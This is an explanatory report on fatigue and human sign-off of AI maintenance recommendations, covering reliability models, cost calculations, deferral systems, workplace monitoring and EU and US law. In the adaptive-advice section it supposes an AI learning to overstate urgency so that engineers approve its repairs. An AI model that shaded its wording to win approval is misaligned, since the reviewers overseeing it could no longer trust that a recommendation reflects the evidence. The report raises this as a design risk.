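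Available time has a wider range of multipliers. According to the Idaho slides, barely adequate time multiplies the error probability by 10, and extra time multiplies it by 0.1. Taken literally, these multipliers imply that a tired engineer with extra time would fail 0.5% of the time, half as often as a rested engineer with the normal amount. Removing time pressure may well help more than rest does, though a multiplier in a table is weak evidence for that.

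The slides also cover a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for utilities, which deals with something closer to a wrong recommendation. One of its decision trees applies when the plant's indications don't match what the operators' procedure says. If the procedure warns about the mismatch, the estimated failure probability is 0.3%. With no warning, it is 1% for operators who have practised that exact situation on a simulator, 10% for those with only general training, and 100% for those with neither. The tree leaves out fatigue, evidently on the view that competence matters far more in this situation.

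Much of this rests on expert judgment. Boring and Blackman examined the origins of SPAR-H's multipliers. Most go back to an older handbook, whose figures combine sparse data with its developers' estimates. Results also depend on who does the analysis. The NRC had several teams apply each of a number of methods and found that analysts can apply parts of them differently, which may change the result. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that NRC staff have since developed.

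Data could replace some of the judgment. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) describes HuREX, a framework that collects operators' errors from nuclear simulators and real events, then estimates error probabilities statistically. A plant could do something similar with reliance drills if it had the thousands of requests needed to compare day and night shifts.

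### When the second reviewer sees the first approval

Many plants would respond to a tired reviewer by asking for a second signature. The older handbook has figures for this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The values usually quoted from it are for a checker who fails to notice somebody else's mistake:

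| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Checker takes their own measurement | 1% |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 5% |
| Routine check with a written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without one | 20% |
| Routine check by a partner in a two-person team, or by a second checker | 50% |

THERP gives these values wide uncertainty ranges, such as 2% to 50% for the 10% value. The values describe checks on things like valve positions in nuclear plants, so they can't be used as miss rates for AI recommendations. Their order is still useful, though. Someone who takes a fresh reading misses the least, and someone who adds a routine second check misses the most.

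Second reviewers do badly partly because they treat the first approval as advice. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a consultancy's review of research, separates independent double checks from primed ones, in which the first checker passes on information that could bias the second. Priming can lead to confirmation bias, which makes the second checker find fewer errors. An engineer who opens the pump request and sees a colleague's name beside "approved" has already seen two answers, the AI's and the colleague's. The engineer may also assume the colleague looked at the spectrum, when the colleague assumed somebody would look at it later.

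Hiding the first approval removes only part of the problem, because both reviewers still read the same AI diagnosis and some mistakes are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations are easy to catch and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Two reviewers who never spoke to each other would both miss 4% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Multiplying their average miss rates of 40% would give only 16%.

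SPAR-H handles this with five levels of dependence. The formulas in the Idaho slides use the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, P, to calculate that reviewer's miss rate when the first reviewer has missed the error. The table applies them to a tired first reviewer who misses 60% of wrong recommendations and a rested second reviewer who would miss 40% when working alone.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate | Both miss the error |
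|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 40% | 24% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 43% | 26% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 49% | 29% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 70% | 42% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 60% |

At high dependence, the two reviewers together miss slightly more errors than the rested reviewer would alone, so the plant would have done better to leave the tired one out. Experts also set these dependence levels, and an analyst has to decide which one applies. A colleague who sees the first approval on the same screen probably belongs under "high", and one who diagnoses the pump without seeing either answer belongs near "zero".

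An independent check is also harder to arrange than to write into a policy. Human Reliability cites focus groups in which intensive-care nurses described obstacles including a ward layout that made it hard to find a second checker, software limits, competing priorities, and checks so routine that people grew complacent. Finding a second checker is even harder at a plant with only one engineer on call.

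### Wait or accept now

The expected loss from wrong approvals is the average loss per recommendation if the plant faced the same decision many times:

expected loss = chance the AI is wrong × miss rate × cost of a wrong approval

For the invented pump, assume that the AI is wrong 5% of the time and that a wrong approval costs $500,000 on average. That average includes the chance of losing the reactor's cooling while the fitters have a healthy pump in pieces. Assume the engineer would miss 60% of wrong recommendations now and 40% after some sleep. Accepting the sign-off now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.60 × $500,000, or $15,000. Waiting until the engineer has slept lowers the expected loss by $5,000, to $10,000.

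Waiting has its own cost, because the bearing may really be failing:

cost of waiting = hours × hourly chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose the engineer needs six hours, and each hour carries a 0.1% chance of a failure that costs $1,000,000. Waiting would cost $6,000 on average and save $5,000, so the plant should accept the tired engineer's decision, although the margin is only $1,000.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a rested review saves $10,000, and waiting is better by $4,000. With the other values unchanged, the two options break even at a 6% error rate. No plant is likely to know its AI's error rate precisely enough to tell 5% from 7%, so a result this close shouldn't decide the matter. The calculation should also use the chance that this particular recommendation is wrong, which may be much higher for an ambiguous reading than for a pump vibrating at 25 g.

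The standby pump matters more than any of these factors. The 0.1% could come from a 1% chance each hour that the bearing seizes and a one-in-ten chance that the standby fails to take over. Without a standby, waiting six hours would cost $60,000, and no plausible difference between tired and rested reviewers would justify the wait.

The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the difference between the tired and rested miss rates. If tired reviewers miss fewer errors, as the sleepless students in Berlin did, waiting costs money and makes the review worse. A plant that is unsure how much fatigue matters can use an average, because the expected loss rises in direct proportion to the miss rate. If it thinks fatigue is equally likely to add 20 points or nothing, the average is 10 points, and waiting saves only $2,500.

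An imperfect readiness check also reduces the benefit of waiting. With the sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier, 77% of the reviewers flagged on a night shift are impaired. If impaired reviewers miss 60% of wrong recommendations and the others miss 40%, waiting for a rested review saves about $3,900 per flagged reviewer instead of $5,000. The AI would then have to be wrong nearly 8% of the time for the savings to cover the cost of a six-hour wait.

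### Adding false rejections

A tired reviewer can also turn down a correct recommendation, so the full rule needs another term:

expected loss = (chance the AI is wrong × miss rate × cost of a wrong approval) + (chance the AI is right × false rejection rate × cost of a false rejection)

Suppose a false rejection costs $50,000, much less than a wrong approval, because the AI will usually raise the alarm again before the bearing seizes. Suppose also that the engineer rejects 10% of correct recommendations when rested and 15% when tired. False rejections then add $4,750 to the expected loss of a rested review and $7,125 to that of a tired one. This raises the benefit of waiting from $5,000 to about $7,400, so waiting is now better than accepting the sign-off at once, even though the AI is still wrong only 5% of the time.

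False rejections matter this much because there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. Each additional percentage point on the false rejection rate costs $475, compared with $250 for a point on the miss rate. Missed errors still account for most of the expected loss here, but a plant that measured only those would overlook about a third of the benefit of waiting.

The direction of fatigue's effect is uncertain here too. Wohleber's drone operators seem to have rejected more correct advice as a two-hour session went on, but the sonar searchers rejected slightly less of it at night. If the tired engineer rejected only 5% of correct recommendations, the benefit of waiting would fall to about $2,600, and accepting now would be clearly better.

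### Comparing the responses

The table applies the full rule to seven responses, using the same assumed values. Figures are rounded to the nearest $100 and include the cost of delay for the checklist and the six-hour wait. In the joint reviews, the repair goes ahead only if both people approve. The checklist is assumed to take half an hour and lower the tired engineer's miss rate from 60% to 50%, but this effect is a guess.

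| Response | Expected loss, AI wrong 5% of the time | Expected loss, AI wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the tired engineer's decision now | $22,100 | $36,800 |
| Make the tired engineer complete a checklist | $20,100 | $32,300 |
| Wait six hours for the engineer to rest | $20,800 | $30,500 |
| Add a rested colleague who sees the first approval (high dependence) | $19,600 | $29,700 |
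| Add a rested colleague who reviews blind (zero dependence) | $17,200 | $22,600 |
| Hand the decision to a rested colleague | $14,800 | $24,500 |
| Let the AI act alone | $25,000 | $50,000 |

When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, handing the decision over works best, even compared with a blind joint review, because each extra person who can veto a repair adds false rejections. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, blind joint review is better than a handover because the additional errors the colleague catches outweigh those false rejections. At both error rates, adding a colleague who sees the first approval is worse than a straight handover.

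These comparisons assume that a rested and competent colleague is available at once. Every hour spent finding one adds $1,000. At 4:30 a.m. the colleague may also be asleep, and could have sleep inertia too if woken.

A forced checklist doesn't require a second person. The half-hour it takes adds $500 in risk to the pump, so it is worth using if it lowers the miss rate by only 2 percentage points when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. It can catch a reviewer who never opened the spectrum, but it helps much less when the reviewer opened it and misread it. The utility institute's method similarly gives credit for self-review under only two of its eight failure mechanisms, not attending to the data and missing a step in the procedure. About half of the Berlin students questioned after a commission error had skipped a necessary reading, so a checklist might have helped them.

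It would be a mistake to multiply the benefits of these safeguards when they are used together. If a second signature follows a checklist, for example, the two people can easily end up ticking the same boxes. The Idaho slides advise analysts to credit only the most certain chance of recovering from an error, especially when there is less than an hour to act.

If the engineer's main problem is sleep inertia, a half-hour pause may be enough. Like the checklist, it costs $500 and needs to lower the miss rate by only 2 points to be worthwhile. A plant could reasonably refuse sign-offs for the first 20 or 30 minutes after waking someone, even where a six-hour wait makes no sense. The rule would need an exception for failures that are minutes away.

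The plant could also split the recommendation. Switching to the standby pump is quick and easy to reverse, but opening the motor is not. If the engineer approves only the switch at 4:30, the suspect bearing stops turning and its pump remains available as an imperfect backup. A rested reviewer can then decide about the repair at ten. Splitting the decision makes waiting less risky, which may be easier than improving anyone's judgment at 4:30. It won't work for a machine without a spare, and starting the standby also carries some risk.

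Letting the AI act alone is the most expensive option in both columns, but how much more it costs depends on the AI's accuracy. Removing the reviewer prevents false rejections but also means that nobody can catch the AI's errors. Under the assumed values, a tired reviewer does more harm than good if the AI is wrong less than about 3.6% of the time, and even a rested reviewer does if it is wrong less than about 1.6% of the time. Some AI systems may already be that reliable on routine recommendations, for which the usual costs would also be lower.

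However, the averages don't account for errors that happen together. Miscalibrated sensors could lead the AI to make the same wrong recommendation for a dozen pumps in one night, and an AI acting alone could take all of them out of service. A plant that automates routine repairs would at least want to limit how many machines the AI can stop at once.

### FALCON and the workload count

These calculations treat each request separately, but reviewing one request can make later reviews worse. An engineer who approves forty routine inspections before midnight may have less attention left for the bearing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for this. FALCON uses learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert.

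FALCON assigns each image in a session of 100 or 200 to either the AI or the human, whose classification is final. A counter, n, records the human's workload, rising by one each time the human gets an image. It never falls during a session, so the model doesn't include breaks. Each new session starts with the counter at zero, as if the human had had a night's sleep.

The counter determines how accurate the human is. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up:

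accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n at the peak)²

After the peak, it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n at the midpoint)))

The parameter k sets how steep the decline is. In a session of 100 images, one example curve with a floor of 70% starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 5 images, and drops to about 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

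FALCON learns by trial and error, earning a point for each correct answer. Without any limit, it might hand the human almost everything or almost nothing, so the designers added a constraint on the human's share of the work. To have the AI handle about 40% of the images, for instance, they require the human's share to stay between 55% and 65%. During training, the system maximises:

correct answers − λ₁ × (human share above the upper limit) − λ₂ × (human share below the lower limit)

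The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ rise automatically while the system breaks the corresponding limit. Each image sent to the human lowers the human's accuracy on later images, so the system performs better when it reserves the human for images that are difficult for the AI.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four systems that assume human performance stays constant. They averaged accuracy across every possible split of the work, from all human to all AI. FALCON beat the best of the others by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points on four sets of images, which included everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. When the team trained the systems on a single fatigue pattern, the advantage grew from 0.8 points for a human who barely tired to 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue. With a human who barely tired, sharing the work was no better than having the human or the AI do all of it.

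The experiments used no real people, only a simulated human that gives the right answer with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The team describes one test as a real-world human study, but in it they applied a published decline in radiologists' performance, from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, to the simulated human's answers about colon tissue. This shows that FALCON can cope with a realistic curve, but whether it can manage a real person remains untested.

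The simulated human also finds blurred images as easy as clear ones and answers without seeing the AI's answer. The simulation therefore leaves out automation bias and any tendency for human and AI to fail on the same hard cases, which makes human help look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some real tasks are more tiring than others and that individuals tire differently.

FALCON would also underestimate the fatigue of an on-call engineer. Its counter doesn't measure sleep or the time of day, so someone woken at 4:30 for the first request of the night has a workload of zero and is treated as fresh. The counter works much better for a colleague who has been reviewing alerts since 10 p.m. When the human is tired, FALCON gives the case to the AI, which a plant that requires a sign-off can't do. Such a plant could still use the counter, but send difficult cases to another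 person and group routine ones for the morning.

### An AI that adapts its advice to the operator

*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) describes an AI that always leaves the action to a person but chooses its advice based on what that person will probably do with it. The example is a maintenance problem, but the person is again simulated, and the model covers motivation rather than fatigue.

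A machine has zero, one or two failures. Neither the AI nor the operator can see the number, so they infer it from the quality of the machine's output. At each step the AI recommends one of four actions: keep producing, inspect, make a small repair or make a major repair. The operator then acts, and both see how much the result was worth.

The paper models a "lazy" operator who is either motivated or unmotivated. When motivated, the operator follows advice to produce, inspect or make a major repair 97% of the time, but never makes small repairs and keeps producing instead. After a major repair, the operator is unmotivated for one step and almost always keeps producing, whatever the AI recommends.

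The AI can't observe the operator's motivation. Instead, a small neural network trained on 10,000 simulated sequences estimates the probability of each possible operator action from the latest output quality and whether the operator followed the last two recommendations. The AI then picks the advice with the best expected long-run result, given these probabilities. Dave and colleagues also prove that the AI's loss from using an approximate model of the operator is at most proportional to the model's prediction error.

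They ran 100 simulations of each strategy. These are the total rewards under what they call the natural reward scheme:

| Strategy | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal plan, carried out exactly | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| Advice adapted to the operator | 8.2 | 14.5 |
| Ideal plan given as advice to the operator | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Adapting the advice recovered about half of the reward lost through the operator's behaviour. Adapting it made almost no difference under a different reward scheme that made repairs unattractive, presumably because the AI had few repairs to recommend and so the operator had few recommendations to ignore.

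A version of this could be modestly useful for the pump. If the AI learned that engineers ignore requests for minor work at night, it could hold those requests until morning and phone only about urgent faults. It could also learn that a tired engineer will read one chart but not five, and send only the most informative one.

But the model leaves out the reason for having a sign-off. It assumes that the operator never has information the AI lacks, so nearly every departure from the AI's plan looks like an operator failure. At the sites that O'Donncha and colleagues studied, people mostly overrode the system because they had information it lacked. An AI trained this way might learn to win approval despite a sound objection. For example, it could learn that engineers approve bearing replacements more readily when the fault is described as urgent, and start describing more faults as urgent. Approvals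 would rise, and the plant could no longer rely on a recommendation's wording to reflect the evidence.

A plant that uses a readiness estimate can avoid this by using it to decide when to send a request, who receives it and how much evidence to include, while keeping the diagnosis and the stated confidence the same for every reviewer.

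## How readiness checks affect workers, and what the law allows

Reviewers will know about the readiness check, and those who could lose money or standing will try to avoid a flag. Supervisors with nobody else to call may ignore a flag. The calculations for the pump left out these changes in behaviour. The check must also be legal, which depends largely on what it measures and who sees the result.

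### Why tired staff keep quiet

According to *Fatigue* (2026), a page from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), maintenance workers may avoid reporting fatigue because they fear losing income from reduced work and opportunities. Companies told CASA that unscheduled maintenance extends the working day and that staff get too little rest, and mechanics can do little about either. The page gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common this underreporting is. But it covers maintenance staff, which is rare in this field, and the motive is plausible.

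Suppose the engineer in the invented plant earns $200 for each call-out, and a flag sends both the request and the fee to a colleague. The earlier night-shift example had 300 impaired reviewers per 1,000 sign-offs. If 60% of them would admit to being too tired when they would lose no pay, a simple question would produce 180 correct flags. If half of those people keep quiet to protect the fee, the number falls to 90. The plant would then accept 90 more sign-offs from impaired reviewers, while fatigue would appear from its records to have halved.

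A plant could detect hidden fatigue by comparing fatigue flags with an estimate from the roster, which staff can't influence in the same way. If the flags disappear while the estimate holds steady, people are probably hiding their fatigue.

Paying flagged engineers the fee anyway would remove one reason to hide fatigue. It would also give a fit engineer a reason to claim tiredness and go back to sleep, but a few unnecessary $200 payments cost little compared with a wrong repair. An engineer's standing is harder to protect than their pay. Someone who is flagged every month may stop getting the interesting jobs, even if they still receive the fee.

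Reaction tests are harder to cheat on than questions, although a worker can still deliberately set a slow baseline. The tests also change behaviour, sometimes for the better. A reviewer who naps before an on-call night because of the test is more alert. A reviewer could also avoid the test by leaving the request unopened until morning, which is worse because the plant then has a delay with no flag to explain it. Sensors can affect workers more directly. Pereira and colleagues warn that motion-capture equipment can hinder workers' movements and change how they normally behave.

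### When supervisors override a flag

Managers can forbid flagged reviewers to approve anything, but the night shift may not follow the rule. Herrmann points out that management's rules only partly determine everyday practice, which depends more on conventions that a group keeps because they solve its problems. At a plant with one engineer on call, an obvious convention is to let a flagged reviewer approve recommendations when nobody else is free.

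Some of these overrides will be right, because many flags are false and waiting can do more harm than it prevents. But a supervisor who keeps phoning flagged engineers and finding that they sound fine will learn to clear them out of habit, and the check will then take time without changing any decisions. Reviewers learn to approve an AI that is usually right in much the same way.

No published field study seems to cover how often supervisors override readiness flags on maintenance sign-offs, or whether reviewers accept such checks. Mining and trucking companies have more experience with fatigue alarms, but those alarms alert a driver, who can pull over within seconds, and the usual consequence is a late load. Good results in those industries wouldn't show what a supervisor does when a readiness flag blocks work on a reactor's cooling pump.

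A plant would therefore need its own records. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides of AI systems and to use patterns of disagreement to improve training and monitoring. Useful records of a readiness flag would include who overrode it, why, who else was available, and whether the recommendation turned out to be right. If one site overrides 90% of its flags and another 20%, staffing is probably the first thing to check.

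A pass can also mislead people. The test in the earlier example passed some impaired reviewers, and no alertness test can show whether a reviewer opened the frequency spectrum. A file entry such as "readiness check passed, 4:31 a.m." looks reassuring, and a second reviewer who sees it may check less carefully. Britain's HSE withdrew its fatigue index partly because people had used it to defend work patterns that clearly needed changing.

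Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint about human review in general. He says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A readiness check could make this worse, because each signed approval would also come with a record certifying that the operator was fit. Recording the result as "not flagged" instead of "fit" would help a little.

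### The argument over monitoring

The safety manager's best argument is that other people bear much of the risk. If the engineer approves the wrong repair, fitters and operators working next to the reactor could be hurt. Leaving engineers to judge their own readiness is also risky, because people assess their own fatigue badly after several short nights. Flags could also help staff. If a third of reviewers fail the check on the sixth night of a rota, the plant has evidence for a shorter rota that complaints alone might never have provided.

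A union could accept all of this and still ask why the plant needs operators' names, since pooled results would show that the sixth night is dangerous. The manager can rightly answer that pooled results can't be used to stop an approval tonight, but stopping individual approvals may bring little benefit. In the earlier example, holding 310 sign-offs prevented about six wrong approvals.

The privacy objection is strongest for on-call staff, because a wristband that measures their sleep has to measure it at home. A few months of recorded bedtimes can suggest a new baby, a second job, an illness or a drinking problem. An on-call engineer may also be unable to refuse the wristband. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studies the EU's AI Act and labour rights, argues that the Act's product-safety approach does not adequately address the power imbalance between employers and workers, and calls for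 additional sector-specific rules.

In an OECD survey cited in *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025), over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. *AI at Work* also cites a European Commission survey that found overwhelming support among workers for rules on AI in the workplace. Workers can want such rules without opposing fatigue checks, and a technician might welcome a check that led to a break.

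Managers can answer much of the privacy objection by collecting less data. The software could delete the score after the sign-off decision, show the supervisor only the flag, and keep both out of personnel files. Workers would have to trust that the policy will last. Pereira and colleagues describe a platform that combines physiological and production data for managers to analyse later but does not trigger any change in the work. This is close to what critics fear, because workers hand over their data and get no relief in return.

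The same survey found that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that affect their tasks. It also reports that a fatigue model trained on one demographic group performed much worse on others, so a purchased system might flag some groups unfairly. Letting reviewers see and dispute their flags would help expose this unfairness.

The objections seem strong enough to rule out continuous sensing at home, given how little evidence there is that it prevents wrong approvals. They are much weaker against a short test or a single question when the request arrives.

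### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Fatigue detection falls outside the ban. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* (ai-act-law.eu) excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotion recognition, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create rules, but this one is clear and doesn't limit the exclusion to transport.

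The risk of breaching the ban on workplace emotion recognition comes from extra features, since a camera sold to detect drowsiness can also score frustration or boredom. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the boundaries of the ban and its two exceptions are not entirely straightforward. A plant that wants only a fatigue score should have the supplier switch off the other features.

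#### When a fatigue check is high-risk

The Act allows high-risk AI but attaches duties to it. For example, employers must inform workers before using it at work. Annex III, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists as high-risk AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A readiness check that moves a sign-off to a colleague might seem to fit both categories.

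The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that AI that measures fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if an employer uses the measurements to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if the use is purely medical or for safety. The table applies the draft to four uses of the same AI-generated score.

| What the plant does with the score | Likely status under the draft |
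|---|---|
| Holds or redirects a sign-off, purely for safety | Not high-risk |
| Shows it only to the reviewer, as support | Not high-risk |
| Also uses it in performance appraisals | High-risk |
| Combines it with punctuality and ratings to assign on-call shifts | High-risk |

The last row adapts a European Commission example, a scheduler that assigns shifts, rest periods and on-call windows partly based on punctuality and customer ratings.

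The safety exemption is narrow because the draft limits it to systems used "purely and exclusively" for safety reasons. A plant that uses scores all year to hold sign-offs for safety would probably lose the exemption if it then consulted those scores when choosing whom to promote. AI that grades how carefully an engineer read the evidence fits the exemption less well than a drowsiness alarm does. The draft counts the quality of someone's work as performance, so this grading looks more like an appraisal.

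Having a human make the final decision doesn't change the classification. The Act's exception for minor procedural tasks never applies to systems that profile people, and estimating one person's fatigue from personal data probably counts as profiling. A check that enforces a fixed limit on working hours is probably not an AI system, because it only applies a rule that people wrote.

The guidelines could still change. The consultation on them closed in July 2026, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not adopted a final version.

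#### Human oversight without rest

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU AI Act therefore covers two of the three things a reviewer needs but not readiness, so a company could meet these provisions with a qualified engineer who had been awake for 24 hours.

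Awareness may not help much either, since many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been warned to check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the companies that build AI and those that use it. For example, the company that builds the AI can put a warning in the interface, but the plant decides how many requests one person reviews in a night.

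Many AI maintenance systems won't come under Article 14. The Commission's draft puts predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines outside the high-risk category because existing safety systems work independently of it. Chemical plants aren't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The position of maintenance systems for power grids is less clear. DNV's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* examined a system that finds weak spots in power cables and concluded that its status would depend on how the operator used it, though this assessment predates the 2026 changes.

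The invented plant might have no duty under Article 14 to have anyone oversee the AI that recommends the repair. But if the plant used fatigue scores in appraisals, the readiness check would be high-risk, and the plant would need a competent person who could override the check's flags.

#### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those that evaluate workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published.

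The delay may last longer for products already on sale. A type of system that reaches the market before the deadline stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so a fatigue monitor launched in 2026 could run in private plants for years without having to meet them. Employers must already support their staff's AI literacy, whatever AI system they use, but the same amendment made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

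#### Health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies, and the AI Act doesn't change it. The GDPR sets much stricter limits on health data than on other personal data. A heart-rate record that reveals an illness would be health data, but a note that the software put a sign-off on hold at 4:31 probably wouldn't be. A fatigue score falls between the two, and a cautious plant would treat it as health data.

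Consent is a weak basis for collecting such data, because staff can seldom refuse their employer freely. The GDPR allows an assessment of an employee's working capacity if national law or a contract with a health professional provides for it, and if someone bound by professional secrecy handles the data. A plant could have its occupational health service run the check and pass on only "go ahead" or "ask someone else". This would take time to set up, but it would keep sleep records away from managers.

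The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Holding one sign-off for half an hour is unlikely to qualify, but the restriction might apply if software removed an engineer from the on-call list after three flags and the engineer lost a large part of their pay as a result.

### What American law allows

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules. The main federal limit is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which allows employers to require a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

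In December 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applied the ADA to wearable devices. It warned that employers may be conducting medical examinations when they make staff wear devices that track heart rate, electrical brain activity or fatigue (EEOC, 2024). In one example from the accompanying fact sheet, an employer may be conducting a medical examination by making a worker wear a watch that collects vital signs and information about how the worker walks.

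The fact sheet lists exceptions for monitoring that a federal safety law requires, for certain employees whose jobs affect public safety, such as police officers and firefighters, and for voluntary health programmes. Nuclear plants can rely on the exception for legally required monitoring, because the NRC's rules require fatigue assessments before some waivers. A chemical plant that follows the refinery industry's fatigue standard can't, because that standard is voluntary. It could argue that the engineer responsible for a reactor's cooling affects public safety, but that would extend the exception beyond jobs like those in the fact sheet's examples.

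A reaction-time test is probably easier to defend than a heart-rate watch. One of the EEOC's long-standing criteria is whether a test measures how well someone performs a task or how their body responds to it, and a reaction-time test is closer to measuring performance. An employer can fairly safely ask how long a reviewer slept, but asking whether they have sleep apnoea counts as asking about a disability. Employment Law Worldview explains that an employer must keep any medical data it collects confidential and in separate files. Regularly refusing the approvals of someone with a sleep disorder could also lead to a discrimination claim.

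The fact sheet is guidance and has no legal force of its own. The EEOC published it a month before the change of administration in January 2025, and a later commission can withdraw it without Congress's approval. Withdrawing it wouldn't remove the limit on medical examinations, which is in the statute, so a plant's policy shouldn't depend on whether the fact sheet is withdrawn.

Various states also regulate the monitoring of employees (Argento, Kelley and O'Brien, 2025, *EEOC Wearable Tech Guidance Highlights Monitoring Scrutiny*). Illinois has the best-known biometric law. A company there must give written notice and get a signed release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. Texas also requires notice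 and consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

Biometric privacy laws affect some readiness checks far more than others. A camera that maps the face to find the eyelids may fall under the Illinois law even if nobody uses it to identify the reviewer, and truck drivers in Illinois have sued suppliers of in-cab cameras. Reaction times and heart rates aren't on the state's list of biometric identifiers.

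### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the check flags the engineer at 4:31, the supervisor accepts the approval anyway, and the fitters open a healthy pump. The standby fails and the reactor overheats. The rules on monitoring don't settle who is responsible. In most legal systems, the employer is liable to outsiders for mistakes that staff make at work. EU law also makes employers responsible for their workers' safety in every aspect of the job, and the workers' own safety duties don't reduce that responsibility.

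A flag showing that an engineer was tired matters mainly as evidence, because once the warning is in the plant's own log, the plant can't say that nobody knew. This could tempt a company to avoid checks or to set a threshold that almost nobody fails. But ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because an injured fitter's lawyer can ask why the plant woke people to make safety decisions and never asked how they felt.

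Within the company, the supervisor should answer for overriding the failed check, but if no other engineer was available, the fault lies mostly with whoever scheduled only one. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the engineer, who failed the check and was then asked to keep working. The NRC's waiver procedure is a useful model because it splits the decision between a manager and a supervisor.

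Rejecting an approval can also do harm. Suppose the engineer correctly approves the repair, but the software rejects the approval because the engineer was slow on a reaction test. The bearing then seizes at seven, although nobody at the plant chose to leave the pump running. To avoid this, the software should send a rejected approval straight to a named person with the authority to accept it, find another reviewer or switch to the standby pump. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, the software should send the request to the next person on a list.

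The supplier may share responsibility if the readiness check was faulty. New EU product-liability rules treat software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026, so an injured fitter could claim against the maker of a defective check. The fitter would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when a tired engineer, a supervisor and an AI all contributed. The rules don't cover damage to property used only for business, so the plant would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the cost of a ruined pump.

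The outcome alone is a poor guide to who acted badly, because a sensible supervisor will sometimes choose the better option and still have an accident. With the values assumed earlier, 3% of the approvals accepted from a tired engineer would be wrong, and 0.6% of the six-hour waits would end in a failure. A fair investigation needs a record, made that night, of the flag, the state of the pump and who was available.
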